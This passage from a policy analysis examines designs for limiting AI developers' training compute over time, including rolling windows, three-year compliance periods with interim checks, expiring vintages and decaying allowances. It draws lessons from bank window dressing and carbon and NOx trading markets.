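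The evidence that averages prevent it is weaker. Crane Data describes a working paper from the US Office of Financial Research, which found that one type of repo borrowing by foreign-owned dealers in the United States had fallen by about 10% at the end of each quarter since July 2008 and rebounded at the start of the next. The paper linked this to foreign banks' efforts to look smaller on reporting day. The dealers operated in the American market, so the pattern matches their owners' reporting rules more closely than their location. A full test would compare the 10% fall with the change at American-owned dealers on the same days and account for differences between the two groups' businesses.

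If a bank cuts its repo book by 12.5% for one day, a snapshot on that day shows the full 12.5% cut, but the average over a 90-day quarter falls by only 0.14%. To lower the average by 12.5%, the bank would have to keep its repo book smaller all quarter, which is what the regulator wants.

The Basel Committee, which sets international standards for bank regulators, recommended quarterly averages for the leverage ratio in 2019. It has since consulted on a similar change for the largest banks, whose extra capital requirements depend on a score based on year-end figures. Finadium reports that these banks would have to use averages over the whole year. The options were month-end, quarter-end or daily values, and the Committee preferred daily ones, according to Retail Banker International's *Big banks called out for window dressing their balance sheets*. Daily values make sense because a month-end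 average would give banks twelve dates to prepare for.

The Committee's own research attributes only about half of the observed year-end contractions to window dressing, according to FX Markets' *Basel Committee prepares crackdown on bank ‘window dressing’*, so even a perfect rule would presumably leave some of the dip. The Committee does not appear to have adopted the change yet, but its October 2025 announcement approving the results of its "end-2024" assessment of these banks (Basel Committee, 2025) doesn't make clear whether it has.

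The bank evidence mainly supports counting training compute every day. A regulator that inspected data centers only at the end of each month would give developers a reason to idle their chips that day. The evidence is less informative about whether the window should roll, because American banks average over fixed quarters. A developer with a fixed quarterly average could still surge across the boundary between quarters, just as it could with a quarterly allowance, so a pacing rule needs a rolling window as well as continuous metering.

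### The costs of a rolling rule

The regulator needs a reliable meter reading for every day on which it checks the total, whereas a calendar account could need only two a year. Less frequent checks save money but let some excess use go undetected. If the regulator adds up the previous twelve calendar months at the end of each month, the developer can use 2 units in the second half of one month, 10 over the next eleven months and 2 in the first half of the following month. That is 14 units in twelve months, yet none of the regulator's totals exceeds 12. In general, checks every d months permit an excess of up to h × d / 2, so daily checks would reduce the excess in this example to about a fifteenth of a unit.

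When a developer rents chips from several cloud companies, each company sees only part of the developer's training. Someone has to add up the companies' figures quickly enough to stop a run in progress. The FAA handles a similar problem by counting all the hours a pilot flies for any airline covered by the rule, and it expects pilots to tell their employers about flights the employers don't know of. For AI training, relying on the developer alone to report the figures would be unwise.

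Metering errors are harder to correct under a rolling window than under a calendar-year allowance. Suppose the limit is 12 units a year, a developer has reported using exactly 1 unit a month, and an audit in September finds that it used 1.5 units in March. Under a calendar-year allowance, the developer can still comply by using half a unit less before the end of December. Under a rolling one-year window, it has been over the limit since March without knowing it, and the correction changes the total for every day until the following March. If fines are charged by the day, a small metering error could lead to a large dispute. To avoid this, the regulator could count an honest error as a single breach and require the developer to reduce its later use by the same amount. Developers would probably also leave some of their allowance unused as a precaution, so the limit would be slightly tighter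 in practice.

Trade is the hardest problem. Under a rolling window, a developer gets its room back after twelve months, which doesn't happen in an emissions market, so anyone who sells 3 units has to specify for how long. If the buyer uses them in March, they count against its limit until the following March, and the seller's limit has to stay 3 units lower for the same period. If the seller's limit rose again in December, the two companies together could exceed their combined limit for the next three months. Each trade would therefore have to be a loan with exact start and end dates, and room for the months before a planned run would cost more than room at other times. Such a market is possible, but it would be much less liquid than one in which every allowance is the same.

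Trade would also weaken the limit on any single developer. If three developers each lent all their room to a fourth, it could use 48 units in a year and never have to turn off its hardware. The combined total would be unchanged, but the fourth developer could train a model four times as large as the rule was meant to allow. A regulator could let developers trade under the yearly window but not under the monthly and quarterly ones. With limits of 2 units in any month and 4 in any 3 months, the fourth developer could then use at most 16 units in a year, however much it borrowed.

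## Multi-year compliance periods with interim checks

A regulator can also total compute use over three years instead of one. This removes two of every three year-end deadlines and lets a developer that loses time in one year make it up in another. Carbon markets in the northeastern United States and California use periods of this length. Both require companies to surrender some of their allowances before the period ends (an interim check), so that no company reaches the final deadline owing allowances for all three years.

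### How RGGI collects allowances

The Regional Greenhouse Gas Initiative (RGGI) is a carbon market that eleven northeastern and mid-Atlantic states run for their power plants. Fossil-fuel plants of 25 megawatts or more generally need one allowance for each short ton of carbon dioxide they emit. The states add up emissions over three-year "control periods". The first began in 2009 and the sixth in 2024.

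In the first two control periods, plants had to surrender nothing until the three years were over. Since the third, which began in 2015, they have had to surrender allowances for 50% of their emissions after each of the first two years and for the remainder after the third. RGGI's *CO2 Budget Source Sixth-Control Period Compliance* gives the example of a plant that emits 1,000 tons every year:

| Year | Emissions (tons) | Allowances due | Deadline | Still owed for past years |
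|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 1,000 | 500 | March 2025 | 500 |
| 2025 | 1,000 | 500 | March 2026 | 1,000 |
| 2026 | 1,000 | 2,000 | March 2027 | 0 |

The debt is largest on 31 December 2026, when the plant has emitted 3,000 tons and surrendered only 1,000 allowances. Without interim checks, it would owe 3,000 on that date, so the checks reduce the largest debt by a third.

The checks are fairly mild. A plant can pass one with any allowance dated within the three-year period or earlier, even if the date is later than the year of the emissions. If a plant falls short, the states freeze its account so that no allowances can leave it, and its own state may impose a fine. A plant that falls short at the end of the three years has to surrender three allowances for every missing one, but RGGI (2013), a summary of the rule change that created the checks, explicitly ruled out triple payment for interim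 shortfalls. (The same change removed an option to stretch a control period to four years.)

### Why the states added the checks

The 2013 summary explains how the interim checks work but not why the states added them. The likely reason emerged ten years later, when the states proposed replacing the three-year periods with a full surrender every year. According to RGGI (2023), power companies might not surrender the allowances they owed under the existing system, because a company could go bankrupt in the middle of a control period or a state could leave the scheme at short notice. Caiazza (2023), in *Caiazza Comments on Third Program Review October 2023*, opposed the change and replied that the states had added the interim checks to guard against this risk. Neither 2023 document mentions evening out emissions from one year to the next.

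The departures so far have been orderly. New Jersey left in December 2011, as ICAP records, and Virginia at the end of 2023. Both states left on the last day of a control period, so neither departure cut a period short.

Carbon Pulse's *RGGI stakeholders question feasibility of renewable energy projects, changes to compliance deadlines* (2023) reported that energy producers were among those who asked the states to reconsider full annual surrender. The states don't seem to have adopted that requirement. When Maryland updated its rules to match the latest regional model, the Maryland Department of the Environment's *Maryland CO2 Budget Trading Program Amendments to COMAR 26.09* (2025) said compliance requirements for power plants would "remain the same".

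A slightly larger share of plants has complied since the interim checks began. RGGI (2012) reports that 206 of 211 plants had met their obligations after the first control period, and RGGI (2015) reports 161 of 167 after the second. RGGI (2024) reports 221 of 222 after the fifth, which included interim checks. This is what one would expect if the checks helped, but only five plants failed in the first period and six in the second, so a few owners' financial troubles could account for the whole difference. States also joined and left the program between these periods.

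Emissions data provide very little evidence about whether plants bunch their emissions around the end of a control period. In the first period, emissions were 33% below the cap of 188 million tons a year (RGGI 2012), so allowances were plentiful. Unused allowances also stay valid in later periods, so a plant has no need to use them up in December of the third year. And a power plant can't shift much of its generation earlier or later, because it has to produce electricity when customers want it. An AI developer, by contrast, can choose when to train, and in the example its unused allowances expire.

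Trading clusters before RGGI's deadlines, as it does in China. The largest transfers between unrelated firms in 2024 came in February, just before the March deadline, and in December, when many futures contracts fall due, according to Potomac Economics' *Annual Report on the Market for RGGI CO2 Allowances* (2025). By the end of 2024, the firms that buy mainly for their own compliance together held enough allowances to pass the March 2025 check. The market as a whole had 62 million surplus allowances, even though the states had been cutting the cap to absorb them. A check that most plants can pass months in advance is unlikely to change how much they emit.

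### California's smaller installment

California's carbon market has used three-year periods since 2015, with smaller and later interim surrenders than RGGI. The California Code of Regulations' *Annual Compliance Obligation* sets the interim surrender at 30% of the previous year's emissions. The code's *Timely Surrender of Compliance Instruments by a Covered Entity* sets the interim deadline at 1 November of the year after the emissions, and the deadline for the balance at 1 November after the period ends. A company that emitted 1,000 tons a year would surrender 300 allowances, then another 300 and finally 2,400. It could wait three years and ten months to surrender some of the allowances for emissions on the first day of the period, compared with three years and two months under RGGI.

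California is stricter than RGGI about which allowances count at an interim check. With a few exceptions, a company can use only allowances dated no later than the year of the emissions, whereas a RGGI plant can cover part of its first-year emissions with second-year allowances. The California rules described here were in force in September 2024. The California Air Resources Board's *Final Regulation Order* has since amended the sections on compliance periods and surrender, but not the section that sets the 30% requirement.

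### What a developer gains from three years

Suppose the developer in the example still receives 12 units every 1 January, but the regulator compares its use with its allowances only over three years. The total limit is 36 units, and unused allowances lapse at the end of the third year.

A three-year compliance period removes most of the pressure to train in December, because allowances left over at the end of the first or second year stay valid. A developer with a delay like Anthropic's, from November to January, would lose allowances only if the delay ran past the end of the third year.

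A long period also helps when a run fails. Suppose the developer starts a 12-unit run in January of the first year and discovers halfway through, in mid-February, that corrupted data have ruined it. The developer has used 6 units and needs 12 more to start again. Under an annual account, it has only 6 left, which last until the end of March. It then has to wait for the next year's allowances, and finishes in mid-February of the second year. Under the three-year account, it can restart immediately and finish in mid-May of the first year. It then has 18 units left for the rest of the three years, 6 fewer than if the first run had succeeded.

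A regulator could instead keep annual accounts and refund the compute that developers lose in failed runs. But developers can still learn a lot from a failed run, and may be able to salvage a partly trained model. Someone would have to decide which runs had failed, and developers would have a reason to call many of their experiments failures. A three-year total avoids this problem because it counts all compute, whether or not a run succeeds.

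Caiazza makes a similar case for long periods in RGGI. Power plants emit more in years with unusually hot or cold weather, and a three-year total lets milder years offset them. The states originally chose long periods to give plants plenty of time to acquire the allowances they needed. By 2023, after consulting their market monitor, they had concluded that the benefits of annual surrender outweighed the loss of flexibility.

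### A boundary three times as large

Because the developer can move use between years, it can also concentrate that use. As under an annual account, it can use one full allowance on each side of a boundary, but each allowance is now 36 units. Suppose it uses nothing until April of the third year, trains at full speed until the end of December, and continues in January with the next period's 36 units. By the end of September it has used 72 units in 18 months without a pause, four times the intended pace. To do this, it must go without training for 27 months before the surge and 27 months after it.

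Over longer stretches, the developer can still exceed the intended total by one period's allowance, which is now 36 units instead of 12. In a suitably placed nine-year stretch, it could use 144 units instead of the intended 108. With annual periods, it could use at most 120.

A single model trained using all 72 units would take six times as much compute as a 12-unit run. Under Nardo's target of 0.2 OOM a year, the ceiling on a single run would take almost four years to grow that much. Few developers would want to train one model for 18 months, because better methods and chips would appear in the meantime. But the same allowances would cover six 12-unit runs one after another, with each model helping to build the next. A developer with three times as many chips could finish the 72-unit run in six months.

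The rush before allowances lapse would also come every third December instead of every year, but it would be larger. A developer that has been cautious for two years could have 36 units at stake in the third, instead of 12. This assumes companies behave like the federal agencies in Liebman and Mahoney's study, which hurried to spend money that was about to expire.

Starting developers' compliance periods in different years would keep their surges from coinciding. Los Angeles staggers the compliance cycles in its smog market in a similar way. However, each developer could still use 72 units around the boundary between its own compliance periods.

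### What the interim check limits

Suppose now that the regulator requires the developer to surrender allowances for a fraction f of its use after each of the first two years. Let U₁ be its use in the first year. If only first-year allowances count at the first check, it has 12 to surrender, so

f × U₁ ≤ 12, and therefore U₁ ≤ 12/f.

With RGGI's 50% check, the developer can use up to 24 units in the first year, twice the intended amount. With a one-third check, the limit is 36, the total for all three years, so a check of one third or less has no effect on the timing of training. California's 30% check would permit 40 units, more than the developer has for the whole period.

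Even the 24-unit limit depends on which allowances count. RGGI holds its check in March, by which time the developer would have received a second batch of 12. RGGI's rule on dates would let those allowances count too, raising the limit to 24/f, or 48 units. Copying either market's rules exactly would therefore let the developer use all 36 units in the first nine months. To get the 24-unit limit, a regulator has to combine RGGI's percentage with something like California's rule on dates.

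The second check is weaker still. By then the developer has received 24 allowances, and the two checks together require

f × (U₁ + U₂) ≤ 24,

where U₂ is its use in the second year. At 50%, this limits use over the two years to 48 units, which is again more than the three-year total. The second check has an effect only if f is greater than two thirds.

With a strict 50% check, the developer can still use 36 units from April to December of the third year and 24 from January to June, for a total of 60 units in 15 months. It then has to wait until the following January to use the last 12, so a 72-unit run takes 24 months instead of 18. The check slows only the end of the surge. In the first twelve months, the developer still uses 48 units, as much as its hardware allows.

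This happens because an interim check tests only whether a company has enough allowances to cover what it has already used. A developer that trains nothing for two years has nothing to cover at either check, and has its full 36 units available in the third year. An emissions regulator can accept this because a plant that emits little for two years and a lot in the third has still covered every ton, but pacing is meant to prevent the burst itself.

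A check after the event also comes too late to stop a run. If the developer used 36 units by the end of September in the first year, it would fail a 50% check the following March, five months after the surge had ended. Freezing its account would only stop it from selling allowances, which it probably wouldn't want to do anyway, and the triple penalty would slow its later training without removing the model. To prevent the surge, the regulator would have to use its meters to enforce 12/f as a limit during the year. If developers can trade, a rich one can also pass the check by buying allowances shortly before the deadline. That gives the regulator better security for the debt but doesn't slow the buyer's training.

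The debt itself matters more for training than for emissions. A developer that used three years' allowances in the first nine months and then went bankrupt would leave behind a trained model, which its creditors could sell. A country that left an international agreement after its developers had used their allowances early would also keep the models. Interim checks reduce these risks, which would probably be reason enough for a regulator with long compliance periods to want them.

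### Checking everything every year

The obvious way to tighten the checks is to raise f to 100%, as the RGGI states proposed in 2023. The developer can then use at most 12 units by the end of the first year, 24 by the end of the second and 36 by the end of the third. It can no longer use allowances before it receives them, so if it goes bankrupt, almost none of its compute use is left without allowances to cover it.

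The disadvantage falls on developers whose runs fail. The developer that lost 6 units in February can't use next year's allowances to start again, so it finishes in mid-February of the second year, as it would under an annual account. Developers that postpone a run are better off, because they can still carry unused allowances forward within the three years.

That carry-over also leaves most of the surge intact. The developer saves its allowances, uses 36 units from April to December of the third year, then uses 12 more from January to March. It again uses 48 units in twelve months, twice as many as an annual account without banking would allow. A stricter check may make the bunching worse, since it stops developers from using allowances early but not late.

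The regulator could also issue 1 unit a month instead of 12 every January and require developers to hold allowances before they use them. The developer would then have only 3 units from the new period to use by the end of March, which reduces the twelve-month total from 48 to 39. It could still use the 36 units it saved in the old period, and a check for use without allowances can't prevent this because the developer already holds those units.

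### Yearly ceilings inside the period

A separate limit on use works better because it applies no matter how many allowances a developer has saved. Suppose the regulator keeps the three-year total of 36 units and adds a limit of 18 in any one calendar year. The developer whose run failed in February can finish its second attempt in May, since the two attempts together use exactly 18 units. A developer that trains nothing in the first year can use 18 units in each of the next two, so it loses no allowances.

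The developer can still use 18 units just before New Year and 18 just after it. This lets it use 36 units in the nine months from mid-August to mid-May, as fast as it could with no ceiling. A calendar ceiling of c units permits up to 2c around New Year, so raising the ceiling by one unit can add two units to a surge. At c = 12 the rule is an annual account again and the long period serves no purpose, while at c = 36 the ceiling has no effect.

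A rolling ceiling removes this doubling. If the developer can use at most 18 units in any 12 months, it can still recover from the failed run, but a surge across New Year can't exceed 18 units. The table compares the designs, all with a three-year total of 36 units. The 50% check counts only allowances issued for the years already completed.

| | No checks | 50% checks | 100% checks | 18 per calendar year | 18 in any 12 months |
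|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most compute in 6 months (units) | 24 | 24 | 24 | 24 | 18 |
| In 12 months | 48 | 48 | 48 | 36 | 18 |
| In 18 months | 72 | 60 | 48 | 42 | 36 |
| In 24 months | 72 | 72 | 60 | 54 | 36 |
| Fastest 24-unit run (months) | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 13.5 |
| Fastest 48-unit run (months) | 12 | 12 | 12 | 19.5 | 27 |

The interim checks affect only surges that last longer than a year. The calendar ceiling begins to help after nine months, and the rolling ceiling after four and a half. None of them slows a single 12-unit run, which still takes three months. A regulator worried about sudden jumps would therefore also need limits over one or three months.

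A ceiling doesn't replace the interim checks either. A developer could use 18 units in each of the first two years, receive only 24 allowances in that time, and go bankrupt owing 12. A regulator could combine the ceiling with a 50% check, which would reduce the shortfall, or require some other security from a developer that wants to use more compute than the allowances it has received so far would cover.

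The end of the third year also remains a boundary. Under the rolling ceiling, a developer could train nothing in the first year of one period, use 18 units in each of the next four years and train nothing in the last year of the following period. If it bunched its use within those four years, it would use 72 units in 40.5 months. If a rolling total of 36 units in any 36 months replaced the fixed period, using the same 72 units would take 52.5 months. The developer could still recover from a failed run by using up to 18 units in a year, and it would no longer face a date on which three years' unused allowances lapsed.

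## Expiry dates and discounts on saved allowances

Three years' unused allowances can lapse on the same day only if they share an expiry date. A regulator that permits banking can avoid this by giving each batch its own expiry date, so that old allowances lapse a few at a time. It can instead let saved allowances lose value gradually, with no expiry date. Under either rule, a developer that postpones a run keeps most of what it saved but has trouble saving enough for a nine-month surge.

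### Vintages

An allowance's vintage is the month or year for which the regulator issued it. New Hampshire runs a small market in allowances for nitrogen oxides (NOx), the gases from power plants and factories that help form smog. Each allowance has a serial number that shows its year. Under the latest version of the state's *NOx Budget Trading Program*, in force since June 2026, a saved allowance still covers a full ton, but the state retires it three years after the year of issue.

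Three years is far too long for pacing. If the developer in the example received 12 units every January on these terms, it could hold 48 units from four vintages at the start of the fourth year. It could then train at full speed for that whole year and the first three months of the next, using 60 units in 15 months.

A developer with allowances of several vintages should hand in the oldest first, because those will lapse soonest. Suppose allowances last a year and the developer has saved 6 units, receives 1 unit a month and uses 1 unit a month. Each month it hands in a six-month-old allowance, so it still has 6 units in reserve ten years later and none of them ever expires. Expiry therefore removes only what a developer saves beyond the allowance's lifetime. A regulator that wanted reserves to run down could deduct the newest allowances first, in which case the 6 saved units would lapse within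 the year, but this would take allowances from developers that had paused for good reasons and gone back to a steady pace.

### One expiry date or many

A shared expiry date creates a new boundary, however long the allowances last. EPA set such a date when it extended a NOx market from the Northeast to much of the eastern United States. To ease the start, it gave states a pool of extra allowances that plants could use only in the first two summers. According to EPA's *NOx Budget Trading Program 2003 Progress and Compliance Report* (2004), the pool for the eleven states that joined in 2004 held 141,152 allowances, on top of 366,475 regular ones a year. In most of those states, any allowances left in the pool after the summer of 2005 expired.

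Issuing allowances in small vintages prevents a large balance from expiring on a single date. Suppose the regulator issues 1 unit on the first of every month and each unit lasts twelve months. A developer that stops training builds up 12 units, then loses 1 unit for every new one it receives. At most 1 unit can expire at the end of any month, whereas under the calendar account 12 could expire on 31 December.

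Let R be the number of units issued per month, V their lifetime in months and h the most the hardware can use in a month. At the start of a surge the developer can have at most R × V units in hand, and R × L more arrive during an interval of length L. The surge bound is therefore

B(L) = min(hL, R(V + L)).

The developer doesn't lose any of its reserve during the surge, because at 4 units a month it uses its oldest allowances faster than they expire. If allowances last twelve months, the developer can use 16 units in four months and then has to slow to 1 unit a month. A 24-unit run takes eleven and a half months, compared with six under the calendar account.

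Over a full year, however, the developer can still use 24 units, just as it could with a calendar account. Spreading the expiry dates smooths the surge without changing how much the developer can save. To reduce that amount, the regulator has to shorten the lifetime of saved allowances. With a lifetime of three months, the developer can use at most 15 units in a year.

### Los Angeles and its two cycles

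In RECLAIM, the Los Angeles smog market that opened in 1994, credits last one year and expire on staggered dates. One set runs from January to December and the other from July to June. The local air district randomly assigned each facility to one of the two cycles, but a facility can use credits from either set if they are valid on the date of the emissions.

In the example, this would mean 6 units each January and another 6 each July, all valid for twelve months. The developer can use the old January units by the end of December, then the July units and the new January ones by the end of March. That makes 18 units in four and a half months. It then has to wait until July for more, so a 24-unit run takes nine months.

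RECLAIM also staggers the dates on which facilities settle their accounts. Holland and Moore's *When to Pollute, When to Abate?* models this feature separately from the overlap between the two sets of credits. The working-paper version reports that the overlap matters a great deal, but that staggered settlement dates make no difference to the outcome because firms can trade away any advantage one date has over another. Holland and Moore (2013), in *Market design in cap and trade programs*, extended the analysis to nine prominent markets and derived conditions under which the timing of compliance has no effect on abatement.

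If every training compute allowance is valid from January to December, moving one developer's audit to June doesn't change when the developer can use its allowances. A regulator that wants to keep allowances from all expiring at once therefore has to stagger the periods in which they are valid.

The model assumes a competitive market, which a handful of AI developers might not form, and the evidence for it is modest. Between 1994 and 2006, RECLAIM facilities used a considerable proportion of credits from the opposite cycle. But when Holland and Moore compared facilities in the two cycles to test whether they traded across cycles and delayed abatement, as the model predicts, they found weak and inconclusive support.

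RECLAIM is better known for its price spike in 2000. In its early years the district issued many more credits than facilities needed, and the surplus lapsed. The district issued fewer credits each year, but many facilities put off installing pollution controls while credits were cheap. Then the California electricity crisis made the region's gas-fired power plants run much more than usual. By the district's figures, the average price of a credit rose from about $4,300 a ton in 1999 to more than $45,000 in 2000. In 2001 the district took the large power plants out of the market, ordered them to install controls and charged them a fee for emissions above their allocations.

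Expiry had removed the reserve that would have softened the crisis, though it didn't cause the crisis. If the credits left over from the 1990s had stayed valid, the power plants could have bought them in 2000. A regulator of AI training might welcome the loss of such a reserve, since developers could not use an old surplus for a sudden burst of training. But the regulator would still want some reserve, for example so that a developer that discovers a dangerous defect in a model can retrain it without waiting months for new allowances.

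### The first phase of the EU carbon market

Allowances in the first phase of the EU carbon market, from 2005 to 2007, all had the same expiry date. Companies could carry them from one year to the next within the phase but not into 2008. The price reached about €30 in April 2006, then roughly halved within days when the first verified emissions data showed that governments had issued more allowances than companies needed. By the end of 2007 an allowance cost a few cents, while allowances for 2008 traded at more than €20.

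A ton emitted in December 2007 therefore cost a company almost nothing, while a ton emitted a few weeks later cost over €20. This gave companies a strong reason to bring emissions forward if they could. There was no obvious rush, as emissions under the scheme rose by less than 1% in 2007 while the economy grew. But few of these companies could have shifted much production by a month or two, whereas an AI developer with spare chips could.

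Trade would make this worse. If several developers held surplus allowances close to a shared expiry date, they would sell them for very little, and one developer with enough hardware could buy them all for a large final run. Small vintages limit how many allowances a developer could buy this way, because only a small part of the stock is close to expiry at any time.

### Progressive flow control

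The northeastern states chose a discount for their NOx market, which ran from 1999 to 2002. They limited emissions only from May to September, when sunlight turns NOx into ozone. They let plants bank unused allowances, but worried that plants would use too many of them in a hot summer, when people use more electricity and smog is at its worst.

Their answer was "progressive flow control". At the end of each season EPA, which administered the program, added up all the saved allowances in the region. If the total came to more than 10% of the seasonal budget, part of every holder's savings lost half its value for the following season. With a budget Q and a regional bank K, the share that kept its full value was

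r = 0.1Q / K.

A plant had to hand in the rest two for one. A holder of b saved allowances could therefore cover

b × r + b × (1 − r) / 2 = b × (1 + r) / 2 tons.

With a budget of 100 and a bank of 40, r is 10/40, or a quarter. A plant with 8 saved allowances can use 2 at full value, and the other 6 cover 3 tons, for a total of 5 tons. If every plant used its whole bank in the same summer, the 40 saved allowances would cover 25 tons. Emissions would exceed the budget by 25%, instead of 40% without the discount.

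The discount softens a surge, but it sets no upper limit. However large the bank grows, each further allowance still covers half a ton.

The states based the 10% threshold on an estimate of how much extra fossil-fuel power they might need if nuclear plants broke down. A regulator of training could set its threshold similarly, by estimating how long a reasonable safety delay might last. Ten percent of the developer's annual 12 units is 1.2 units, a little over a month's steady use. A six-week delay like Anthropic's would save 1.5 units. With r = 0.8, 1.2 of those units would keep their full value and the other 0.3 would count for half, so the developer could still use 1.35. A developer that saved for two years would have 24 units, which would cover only 12.6 units of use. With the allowances for the third and fourth years, it could use 36.6 units in just over nine months, compared with 48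 in twelve months under unlimited banking.

These figures assume that the regulator applies the formula to each developer's own bank. EPA considered this approach in 1997, when it proposed the larger program, but chose the northeastern states' regional version, partly to limit disruption for plants that would move from one program to the other. The individual version is much better for pacing. Suppose four developers receive 12 units a year each and only one of them saves a year's allowance. A pooled formula compares a bank of 12 with a budget of 48, so r is 0.4 and the saved units cover 8.4, compared with 6.6 under the individual formula. The developer most likely to surge gets a smaller discount because the others have saved nothing. Conversely, a developer that saved 1.5 units during a safety delay would lose almost half of them if its three rivals had each saved 12.

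### What the discount did

The discount applied every year after the first. EPA's *Progressive Flow Control in the OTC NOx Budget Program* (2004) shows that the regional bank still more than doubled, from 43,585 allowances after the 1999 season to 94,163 after 2002, or over 40% of the annual budget. The share of banked allowances that holders could use at full value fell from 50% in 2000 to 27% in 2002. Emissions stayed below the budget in every season, as the states wanted, but EPA saw too many other influences on emissions to attribute this to flow control.

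The price of saved allowances did respond, averaging $150 to $250 less than the price of current-year allowances. Instead of handing in two old allowances, a plant that was short by a ton could therefore sell them and buy a current one. If a current allowance cost $1,000, the plant would get $750 to $850 for each old one and keep $500 to $700 after the purchase.

Yet about 90 of roughly 350 facilities did surrender allowances two for one, some 26,500 in all, mostly because the old allowances all expired at the same time. When the market merged into EPA's larger program after 2002, the authorities retired every old allowance. Most states gave plants new allowances in proportion to the old ones they still held, but no state counted the 1999 vintage. Pennsylvania also left out the 2000 vintage, and Maryland ignored saved allowances altogether. Owners of the excluded allowances could use them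 by the end of 2002, sell some of them to plants in states that would count them, or lose them. These owners accounted for about 90% of the two-for-one surrenders. In 2002 plants surrendered almost 7,000 allowances of the 1999 vintage two for one, and only 566 were left to retire.

As in China, the rush before the expiry date was in paperwork rather than emissions. Plants used the expiring allowances to cover emissions they had produced anyway, and saved newer ones that would count toward the exchange. An AI developer could do the same if it had enough ordinary training to use up its old allowances. A developer with more expiring allowances than it would normally use would have to train more or let the extra ones expire.

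Only about 2,600 of the allowances surrendered two-for-one would still have had value after the merger. They were surrendered in 55 transactions, half of which involved six allowances or fewer, so the owners may have preferred a small loss to the trouble of finding a buyer. Industrial plants, which mostly had less trading experience than power companies, produced nearly 6% of the emissions but surrendered about a quarter of these allowances. EPA found the overall burden minor, though the discount sometimes affected plants for reasons unrelated to smog. AI developers would be few, large and well advised, so they would probably make fewer such mistakes.

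The larger program kept flow control until 2008, with similar results. EPA reported in July 2009 that holders could use only 22% of their saved allowances at full value in the 2008 season. The two-for-one rule removed 1,329 additional allowances, less than 0.3% of all those deducted that year. The bank grew to 273,208 allowances, about half of a year's budget.

Critics rightly objected that flow control does not control when plants emit within the season. Smog forms over hours or days, but flow control limits only how much of the bank plants use over five months, so they can still run at full capacity on the hottest day of the year. Peak emissions did fall. The highest daily total in 2008 was 4,203 tons, lower than in any earlier year of the program, and on the ten days with the highest electricity demand, plants emitted 44% less NOx per unit of fuel energy than in 2003. But this happened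 because regulators lowered the seasonal budget, which led plants to install controls and switch fuels. A discount on saved compute allowances would likewise not limit a developer's short bursts, so the regulator would still need a rolling limit over one to three months.

When the program ended, its successor accepted all the old allowances one for one, with no time limit, so anyone who had held on to discounted allowances got their full value back. By contrast, after the previous market closed in 2002, about 25,000 new allowances replaced most of its bank of 94,163. Fraas and Richardson (2010), in *Banking on Allowances*, call EPA's record in these transitions mixed and warn that upsetting holders' expectations can make prices volatile and damage the regulator's credibility. Developers that expected a discount to disappear would save more, and those that expected savings to be canceled would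 rush to use them. A regulator could reduce this speculation by removing discounted allowances from a developer's account as they lose value, instead of applying the discount when the developer uses them.

### Continuous decay

Under continuous decay, the regulator removes a fixed percentage of every developer's saved allowances each month. Suppose the developer saves 1 unit a month and 10% of its bank lapses monthly. If the bank is Bₙ after month n, then

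Bₙ₊₁ = 0.9 × Bₙ + 1.

The bank stops growing when the monthly loss equals the monthly addition (0.1 × B = 1), so it can't exceed 10 units. Starting from zero, it reaches 4.7 units after six months, 7.2 after a year and 9.2 after two years. If a developer saves s units a month and a share δ of its bank lapses each month, the bank can't exceed s/δ units.

The developer loses the same share of its savings every month, so no deadline gives it a reason to rush. The monthly loss starts small and grows as the savings do. A developer loses about a tenth of a unit if it delays training for six weeks for safety reasons, and almost 5 units if it doesn't train for a year.

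Continuous decay turns out to be the exponentially weighted total from the rolling limits in another form. If allowances arrive at a rate R, the developer uses them at a rate u and the rest decay at a rate δ, the bank B changes according to

dB/dt = R − δB − u.

The developer's room under a weighted total follows the same equation, with δ = 1/τ, so the surge bound is the same. With δ = 0.1, the developer can get at most 8.6 units ahead of a steady pace. Developers can trade more easily under the banking version because an allowance decays at the same rate whoever holds it. A sale therefore doesn't need the start and end dates that a loan under a rolling window requires.

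The table compares the designs. In the last column, allowances arrive and decay evenly through the month.

| | 12 each January, valid one year | 6 each January and July, valid one year | 1 a month, valid one year | 1 a month, valid 3 months | 1 a month, 10% decay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most compute in 1 month (units) | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| In 3 months | 12 | 12 | 12 | 6 | 11.6 |
| In 6 months | 24 | 18 | 18 | 9 | 14.6 |
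| In 12 months | 24 | 24 | 24 | 15 | 20.6 |
| Fastest 12-unit run (months) | 3 | 3 | 3 | 8.5 | 3.4 |
| Fastest 24-unit run (months) | 6 | 9 | 11.5 | 20.5 | 15.4 |

A decay of 10% a month does little to slow a 12-unit run. With a decay of a third a month, the bank could not exceed 3 units and the run would take 9.4 months, but a six-week delay would erase about a third of a unit of saved allowance.

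### Choosing the rate

In an emissions market, a saved allowance covers the same ton whenever its owner uses it. In AI, better algorithms let developers get more from each unit of compute, so a developer that waits can train a better model with the same saved allowance. A regulator could set the discount to cancel this gain. If the compute needed for a given result halves every H months, the discount that keeps a saved unit's effective value constant is

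d = 1 − 2^(−1/H) per month.

The best-known estimate of H comes from Ho and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They analyzed language models released between 2012 and 2023 and found that the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance had halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of about five to fourteen months. That range leads to very different discounts:

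| Halving time | Gain in efficiency per year | Discount per month | Share of a saved unit left after a year | Largest bank from saving 1 unit a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 months | 5.3 times | 12.9% | 19% | 7.7 units |
| 8 months | 2.8 times | 8.3% | 35% | 12.0 units |
| 14 months | 1.8 times | 4.8% | 55% | 20.7 units |

If the regulator assumed eight months and the true figure was five, a unit saved for a year would, after the discount, do 1.9 times as much as it could have done when issued. If the true figure was fourteen, it would do 0.64 times as much.

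The real uncertainty is wider than the interval. The estimate covers how well models predict text after their main training, so it misses much of what developers have since gained by teaching models to reason step by step. Gundlach and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, also found that the gains depend heavily on scale and that small models have progressed much more slowly than earlier estimates implied. A single discount rate would then be too harsh on small developers and too lenient on those at the frontier. The rate of progress may also change quickly if AI systems take over more of the research.

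It is also doubtful whether the regulator should cancel the gain at all. Next year's new allowances will benefit from the same algorithms, so a 12-unit run on saved allowances will be no more dangerous than a 12-unit run on new ones. The added danger comes from combining saved and new allowances, and it depends on the size of the developer's bank. If algorithmic progress is slow, a discount that only offsets it would let the bank grow to almost 21 units.

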